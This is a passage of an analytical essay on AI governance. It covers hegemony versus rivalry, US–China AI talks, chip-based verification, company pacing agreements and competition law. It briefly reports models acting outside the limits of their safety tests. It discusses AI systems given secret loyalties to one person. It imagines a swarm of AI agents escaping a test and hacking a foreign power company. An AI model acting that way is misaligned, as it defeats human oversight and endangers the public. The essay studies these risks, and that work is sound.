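| Smaller developers | Get free tools and common standards | Need licences, or lose access | Can build on open models |

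American companies and the American government wouldn't necessarily both gain. In the New '90s scenario, the government directly controls AI development, so a company's owners could lose control of their business just as its technology became most valuable. The government might also gain less than it hopes from being first. Pavel and colleagues say it isn't clear whether a country must lead in AI to get most of the benefits or only follow quickly.

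An ally can benefit from American power and be harmed by it at the same time. Farrell and Newman describe how the United States used its position in the internet to collect data over its allies' formal objections. European governments that protested also relied on American intelligence for their security. An American hegemon in AI could protect its allies from attack while monitoring how they use its models.

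Even a benevolent United States would have the most trouble winning over China. Suppose China gains 2 from American safety goods but counts American control over its future as a loss of 5. China would still be 3 worse off even if it got the goods for free. To make its dominance acceptable, the United States would have to reduce China's fear of American control, for instance by letting Chinese experts check what it was doing.

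Middle powers such as India and Brazil may have the strongest reason to prefer rivalry, provided it stays peaceful. During the Cold War, India got a steelworks from the Soviet Union and food aid from the United States. Snidal showed with simple models that a hegemon's decline can leave the whole group better off and make the division of benefits fairer. His result runs against hegemonic stability theory, but it holds only if the remaining countries cooperate, as some middle powers hope to do through joint AI projects. If the two great powers instead cut off anyone who deals with the other, middle powers lose their bargaining position.

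Poor countries can't count on either great power for AI aid. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that donors often concentrated their foreign aid on places where they had special interests, such as past or present colonies. AI aid could follow the same pattern, so a country near a contested sea might get data centres while a poorer one inland gets very little.

A poor country's government may also gain while its people lose. In RAND's Authoritarian Advantage scenario, China offers surveillance systems, infrastructure and shared computing power in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. The surveillance systems let rulers find and repress dissidents with near-perfect accuracy. An American supplier could sell similar tools, so people in these countries would need protection from their own governments whichever power was dominant.

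Smaller developers benefit from rivalry mainly because it keeps open models available. They would do well under a benevolent hegemon that gave them safety tools and let them buy chips. If the hegemon were an AI company, though, they would depend on a competitor for access to the best models, and that competitor would have a commercial reason to keep them small.

### Would a leader share the benefits?

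Many of these losses would matter less if the leader shared what it gained. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer China a share of the peaceful benefits once the race is clearly won. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy.

Believable promises could also make the race safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team takes more precautions when it minds less if its rival wins.

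The windfall clause is easy to sign early, while the windfall is still uncertain. If a company thinks it has a 10% chance of eventually earning $1 trillion a year and promises to give away 20% of that, the promise has an expected cost of $20 billion a year. If the company succeeds, keeping the promise will cost $200 billion a year, and the company will have far more money and influence to help it escape the commitment.

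OpenAI has already changed a promise of this kind. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and said anything beyond the cap would go to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it dropped the cap and instead gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company. That stake could be worth a great deal, but the people who were supposed to benefit had no vote on the change.

States also have a mixed record of keeping commitments to share technology. The United States shared civilian nuclear technology as promised, but broke Roosevelt's promise to keep working with Britain on nuclear weapons.

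A leader is more likely to keep its promise while it still needs something from other countries. The United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, so those countries could retaliate if it broke its promise. But Pavel and colleagues assume in the New '90s scenario that the United States has become far less reliant on the rest of the world. It could then share the benefits out of generosity, or to keep other countries peaceful, but no other country could force it to.

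Others would be safer if the leader handed over something valuable before it became dominant. It could transfer shares in AI companies to an international fund, or build data centres in countries that would control them. But a company can issue new shares that dilute the fund's stake, and a data centre is less useful if the owner of the best model refuses to let it run there.

### Abuse of power at home

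Even the dominant country's citizens might not gain, because the technology that gives their government power over other countries could also give a few officials or executives power over the citizens themselves. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought in 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how that might happen.

Someone who wants to seize power has usually needed soldiers, police and civil servants, and enough of them can refuse. AI systems could replace many of these people. Davidson and colleagues describe three dangers:

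- A head of state or a company could deploy AI systems that are loyal to one person instead of to the law.
- Developers could give AI systems secret loyalties that remain after a government or army has adopted them.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is extremely good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

These dangers could arise without the United States dominating other countries, and in several countries during a close race. But a single project far ahead of the rest makes exclusive access more likely, because nobody outside it has a comparable system to detect or resist a plot. A country may also want secrecy to protect its lead, and that makes secret loyalties harder to find.

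The United States has misused information power before without anyone seizing control of the government. Farrell and Newman describe how American intelligence agencies collected internet data in bulk, including Americans' data that they classed as "incidental". Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 led to reforms that partly limited the government's access to Americans' data. Those reforms depended on an insider who was willing to speak. An agency that used AI for the same work would need fewer people and so would have fewer potential whistleblowers.

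But a country can be dominant abroad without concentrating control at home. It could keep several AI companies, give courts and legislators their own technical experts, and let independent auditors check models for hidden loyalties. Davidson and colleagues recommend audits, wider access to powerful systems, and rules against using AI for coups. If the United States were the dominant country, these measures would protect Americans better than foreigners, who can't vote in American elections and have weaker rights in American courts.

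### One holder or many?

Defenders of concentration can reply that dividing power among many actors might be even more dangerous. In RAND's Wild Frontier scenario, AGI becomes cheap enough for corporations, criminals and political radicals to use. Careful developers can't prevent others from releasing unsafe systems, and governments have to deal with cyberattacks, mass automation and hostile states at the same time. Many of the experts Pavel and colleagues interviewed thought a world with few AGI systems might be easier to govern. Some also worried about what concentrated power would do to democracy.

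Whether one holder of frontier AI is safer than many depends partly on whether other holders could contain the damage from a misuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single holder has a 5% chance of abusing its power, and that nobody could limit the damage, which would be 100 units. The expected harm is 5 units. If twenty holders each have a 1% chance of misusing their systems, the expected number of misuses is 0.2, so many holders are safer only if the average misuse does less than 25 units of damage. That is plausible if the other nineteen can contain the damage, but not if one holder can release a deadly engineered virus before anyone responds.

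Pavel and colleagues make opposite assumptions about attack and defence in their two most pro-American scenarios. In the Multilateral Coalition, defence keeps pace with attack, and wide use of AGI helps society protect itself. In the New '90s, AI is much better at finding security flaws than at fixing them, so the US government keeps it under direct control. The best arrangement may therefore differ between capabilities. Spreading a tool that repairs software would make most people safer, while a tool that helps design viruses might be safest if very few actors, or none, had it.

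## Can safety goods be supplied without a dominant actor?

A dominant actor would be unnecessary if a few large ones could supply the same safety goods together. Snidal argued in 1985 that they often can. He used the term "k-group" for the smallest set of actors who together gain enough from a shared good to supply it. Olson's privileged group is a k-group with one member. Early hegemonic stability theory assumed that free trade could be reliable only with something like a privileged group. Gowa notes that this was one of the assumptions critics later attacked.

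### Two payers instead of one

In the earlier example, a good cost 10 and was worth 20 to a group of five, and one actor gained enough to buy it alone. Suppose instead that two actors gain 7 each and the other three gain 2 each. Neither large actor will buy the good alone, because it would pay 10 to get 7. But if the two split the cost, each pays 5 and has a net gain of 2. The three small actors each gain 2 without paying, and the group's net gain is 10, the same as with a hegemon.

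Each large actor can offer to contribute its 5 on condition that the other pays too, and get the money back if the other doesn't, so neither risks anything by making the offer. This works well when the parties pay once and both can see the payments.

Many safety goods are harder to supply because actors must keep contributing to them. Restraint, for example, has to continue every month. Suppose a good takes 10 units a month to supply and is worth 20, and that contributing 5 supplies half of it. If both large actors contribute 5, each gets a benefit of 7, for a net gain of 2. If one cheats by contributing nothing, it gains 3.5 and the other loses 1.5. Once the honest actor finds out, it stops contributing, and both get nothing for the rest of the year.

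| How long the cheating goes unnoticed | Cheat's total for the year | Total if both stay honest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.5 | 24 |
| 3 months | 10.5 | 24 |
| 6 months | 21 | 24 |
| 7 months | 24.5 | 24 |
| 12 months | 42 | 24 |

Cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for about seven months, so the monitoring can be slow and imperfect. The example ignores that both actors would still be tempted to cheat in the final month if they knew which month it was. It also assumes that the honest actor loses little before it discovers the cheating. If three months of secret work could give the cheater a decisive strategic advantage, discovering it in the fourth month would be too late.

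The deal can also fail when everyone is honest, if the two large actors care about their relative position. Suppose they split the cost 6 and 4. The one that pays 6 gains 1, while its rival gains 3. If the actor paying 6 counts half of its rival's gain as a loss, it values the deal at −0.5 and refuses.

| How much of a rival's gain counts as a loss | The most either large actor would pay towards the 10 |
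|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| Half | About 5.7 |
| All | 5, and it would gain nothing |

Rivals who care only about their own gains can split the burden almost any way between 3 and 7. The more they care about relative position, the more exactly they have to agree on what a fair share is. That's hard when the shares are things like months of delay, which burden the leader and the follower unequally. Snidal argued in 1991 that concern about relative position matters most between two states and matters less as more states join, which makes two great powers the difficult case.

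In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) agreed with Snidal that cooperation need not vanish when a hegemon declines, but they called his defence of the claim ill-founded and offered a different model.

### Are the United States and China a k-group?

For restraint in the pace of AI, they probably are. By Epoch's figures, the two countries have about four-fifths of the AI computing power added since 2022, and their companies build nearly all the leading models. Each has reason to worry about its own systems as well as the other's. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* notes that Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both acted outside the limits of their safety tests in 2026, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done the same.

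China and the United States held the first round of a dialogue on AI in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. During Xi Jinping's subsequent state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, with another round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

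The United States and China describe the dialogue slightly differently. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*) and says both leaders agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Xinhua used "artificial intelligence" instead. The fullest American description comes from a speech by Bessent, who promised exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

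| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Protect both countries from risks and prevent misunderstandings | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Incidents | A direct channel for prompt warnings | A communication channel |
| Testing before release | Exchange best practices | Not in the September announcement |
| Human control | Keep human judgment in command, including in major military actions | Keep AI under human control, with no stated military limits |

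"Benefits" could mean a great deal to China, which would like better access to chips. Including AI in the trade talks makes it easier to exchange concessions on AI for concessions on trade, which Keohane saw as an advantage of institutions. But a dispute over tariffs could then also end the talks on safety.

It isn't clear whether the November round took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th, and on the 24th Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned. In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri argued that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

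Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had intended to raise AI there, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Bessent told CNBC afterwards that the presidents had agreed that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) presents Bessent's account alongside the Chinese one, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control.

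Even a written promise to keep humans in charge of military AI would leave many questions unanswered. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether an officer could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. It also notes that Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the idea isn't new. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It's hard to imagine how they could, because an inspector would need to watch a foreign army make decisions during a war.

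The incident channel is much more promising. Suppose a swarm of American AI agents escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese power company. The Chinese government could mistake this for an American attack. Both governments would have selfish reasons to use the channel, the United States to explain quickly what had happened and China to listen. The channel could still fail if a government used "our AI escaped" as an excuse for deliberate hacking, or if the company responsible told its government too late. But either side can gain from the channel without giving up any of its position in the race.

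Restraint would require the United States and China to give up more, and their recent behaviour suggests that relative position matters a great deal to them. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the two countries promised in Shenzhen to cooperate more on AI, only days after the United States had tightened its chip controls. China's foreign ministry was still denouncing those controls in early December, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*.

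TechRadar also quotes Bessent as saying that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own. If he's right, China is accepting worse chips today to become less dependent later. The low orders are early evidence that loosening the controls would do little to slow China's push for self-reliance.

### Could either side check?

Sceptics say the United States and China can't rely on each other's promises to hold back, because neither could verify them. Inspectors can't tell from outside whether a data centre is training a model or serving customers, and letting them in could expose the secrets that Vaynman and Volpe worried about. Developers also keep finding ways to train a given model with fewer chips, so a banned project becomes easier to hide each year.

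Researchers who work on hardware-based verification think the chips themselves could provide much of the evidence. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from DeepMind, proposes a system that works roughly like this:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory onwards, so that inspectors know who owns each one.
2. Each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on. The fingerprint is a short code that doesn't reveal the weights but would change if they did.
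3. The developer keeps records of how it trained its models.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random and check whether the recorded training would have produced their fingerprints. They can repeat small pieces of the training to find out.

The inspectors could do this on computers that both countries trust, so the model wouldn't have to leave the developer's control.

Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1% of them for a banned training run. If inspectors choose 300 at random, the chance that they pick at least one from the run is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the run uses 5% of the chips, they need to check only about 60 for the same chance.

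The obvious way to cheat is to use chips that the inspectors don't know about. Gulf News reports that the head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. A country could run a banned project on smuggled chips, and inspectors wouldn't find it by checking the declared ones, however many they sampled.

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, also describes a way to check a chip's location by sending it a coded message from a trusted computer and timing the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. This could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia had gone elsewhere, or at least that it had stopped replying. It wouldn't reveal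 the location of a chip that didn't reply, but very large data centres are hard to hide, partly because of the power they use. One with 100,000 H100 chips would need about 150 megawatts.

China is also moving away from American chips. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. Features built into Nvidia's products wouldn't cover those chips, so China would have to build similar features into its own. Each country would then want to inspect the other's design for hidden ways to spy on or disable its computers. American and Soviet engineers would have had much the same worry if they had shared the details of their warhead locks.

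Nobody could verify a broad agreement today, as the sceptics say, but it would be too strong to say that nobody ever could. In a few years inspectors might be able to count most large collections of chips and detect a very large banned training run within months. Small experiments and better algorithms would be much harder to detect. Reinforcement learning adds to the difficulty because it requires the model to produce huge numbers of answers, which makes it look similar to serving customers. A limit on the largest training runs therefore looks possible to check, but a ban on making AI more capable does not.

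### Agreements among companies

The leading companies could form their own k-group. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for slower development so that safety research could catch up. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

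An evaluator inside an AI company can see what the company is training before the public does, so rivals would not have to take the company's word that it was holding back. But the evaluator would need to be free to tell those rivals, and a company might prefer an evaluator without that freedom.

Altman agreed with the call and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk's endorsement of the essay, "Dario is right", included no commitment. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. Trump also rejected the idea, and the German Marshall Fund quotes him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

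Meta's absence matters because its models ranked third in September. If OpenAI and Anthropic were three months ahead of Meta, they could pause together for about three months before it caught up. After that, the k-group for restraint would need to include Meta as a third member, and then perhaps a fourth in China. Each member of a larger group would also have more rivals to watch.

The companies already cooperate in easier ways through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum develops common safety practices, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about flaws and threats in their models. This shared information is a club good, and members have good reason to contribute because an attack that works on one company's model often works on another's. The Forum doesn't limit how fast its members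 develop AI. The White House accord gives several of the same companies another reason to meet, but it doesn't limit the speed of development either.

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it, a much more drastic step than pausing. Under the charter, this might happen when the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

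In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, keeping this promise would help greatly, since it would remove one team and might widen the winner's lead. But OpenAI decides whether the rival shares its values, and it would make that decision just when it had the most to lose by giving up. OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause so far, and matching Anthropic's promise on evaluators is a much smaller commitment than offering to help Anthropic win.

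### Where competition law bears on a pause

Competition law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to release fewer products or to release them later. Section 1 of the American Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union is similar. Companies that agreed to delay their best models would limit what customers can buy, and might well earn more from their old ones.

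If AI companies agreed to pause development, a safety motive might not protect them from antitrust liability. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that barred members from bidding against one another on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous and said that such a claim belonged with Congress. Courts have yet to decide whether they would treat a pause in AI development the same way, but the companies' lawyers would worry about it.

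The suspicion is reasonable, because rivals can also agree to be less careful. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over technology to clean diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the scheme. The companies had agreed not to clean the exhaust better than the law required, though they could have. AI companies that met to set a safety standard could similarly set a low one and promise not to exceed it.

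Competition law leaves AI companies more room to share reports of security flaws or publish common tests than to agree on a limit on the pace of development, provided they don't use the meetings to discuss prices or launch dates. Each company can also decide by itself to accept evaluators. The safest route to a limit on pace is a law or a regulator's order that applies to everyone. Companies can lobby for one together, and it would also cover unwilling companies. In the United States, companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan, though an administration that opposes slowing down may not give them the answer they want.

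### A multinational project and "Chips for Peace"

Some countries outside the two great powers would like to cooperate without waiting for either. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that middle powers pool their talent, money and computing power to build advanced AI together. The appeal is partly independence, because a country whose hospitals and ministries run on American models could lose access to those models overnight, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026.

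The cost would be high but perhaps not prohibitive. One estimate cited earlier put the cost of training a model like GPT-6 at $25 billion to $75 billion, so ten partners splitting it equally would each pay $2.5 billion to $7.5 billion for one such model. They would have to keep paying as the frontier moved, and each would be tempted to let the others pay more. They would also need chips from companies that the United States can forbid to sell to them.

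A project like this could do a lot of good if it concentrated on safety research, tests and tools for defenders. Britain's institute already supplies some of these with far less money. If the project tried to overtake OpenAI and Anthropic, though, it would add another team to the race. Its members might then need to hold their own project to the same restraint they had wanted from the Americans.

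Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a coalition of countries that control the supply of advanced chips, led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe AI widely, and keep countries outside the coalition from undermining these rules, mainly by limiting their access to chips. If the coalition did all this and managed to act as a single actor, it would be a hegemon, with dominance shared among several governments.

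This has two advantages over Aschenbrenner's plan. The members accept rules for their own companies as well as for everyone else, and outsiders can start to benefit before anyone has won. But the better a country's alternatives are, the less the coalition can demand in return for its AI. Suppose a country values the coalition's AI at 4 and puts the burden of following the rules at 3. Joining would give it a net benefit of 1. If it can download a Chinese model worth 2 to it with no conditions, it will do that instead. The coalition would have to improve its offer or accept weaker rules.

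A member that broke the rules could keep its chips, so the coalition would do better to share rented computing power or access to models, which it could withdraw. Members would then want protection against the United States cutting them off for reasons unrelated to safety.

China is the main difficulty. If the coalition excludes China and denies it chips, the plan will look to Beijing much like the controls it already resents. If the coalition invites China to join on equal terms, it loses much of its power to deny chips to outsiders but becomes the k-group needed for restraint.

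### Which arrangement suits which good?

The table applies all this to the seven safety goods from earlier. Most entries are guesses about what each arrangement could do if its members were reasonably serious.

| Safety good | US–China agreement | Agreement among companies | Middle-power project | Chips for Peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | On topics that don't help capability | Yes, as now | Yes | Yes |
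| Evaluation methods | Protocols and less sensitive tests | Yes | Yes, but needs access to others' models | Yes |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents that cross borders | Yes, among members | Only its own | Could require them from members |
| Early access for defenders | Unlikely | Yes, for chosen customers | Once it has a strong model | Yes, as a benefit of joining |
| Secured model weights | General standards | Yes, for members | Only its own | Could require it of members |
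| Restraint in pace | Yes, if both can check | For as long as outsiders lag, if the law allows | No | Among members, while outsiders lag |
| Enforcement against reckless developers | Yes, if they act together | No | No | Through the supply of chips |

The first three goods can be supplied without a hegemon. Early access and secure weights mostly depend on the companies that own the strongest models being willing to pay for them, and on a government pushing those companies if they aren't.

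Restraint and enforcement are much harder to supply, and neither can last more than a few months without both the United States and China. If the two governments reached an agreement, they could also press smaller developers everywhere to follow it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with the non-proliferation treaty. At present they have an incident channel and a verbal understanding that each government describes differently.

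Smaller arrangements could make a larger one between the United States and China easier to reach. Evaluators who have spent several years inside OpenAI and Anthropic would know what an inspector needs to see and which secrets a company can safely keep. A body that started work only after the two countries had signed an agreement would probably have much less time to learn this than the IAEA had before the non-proliferation treaty.
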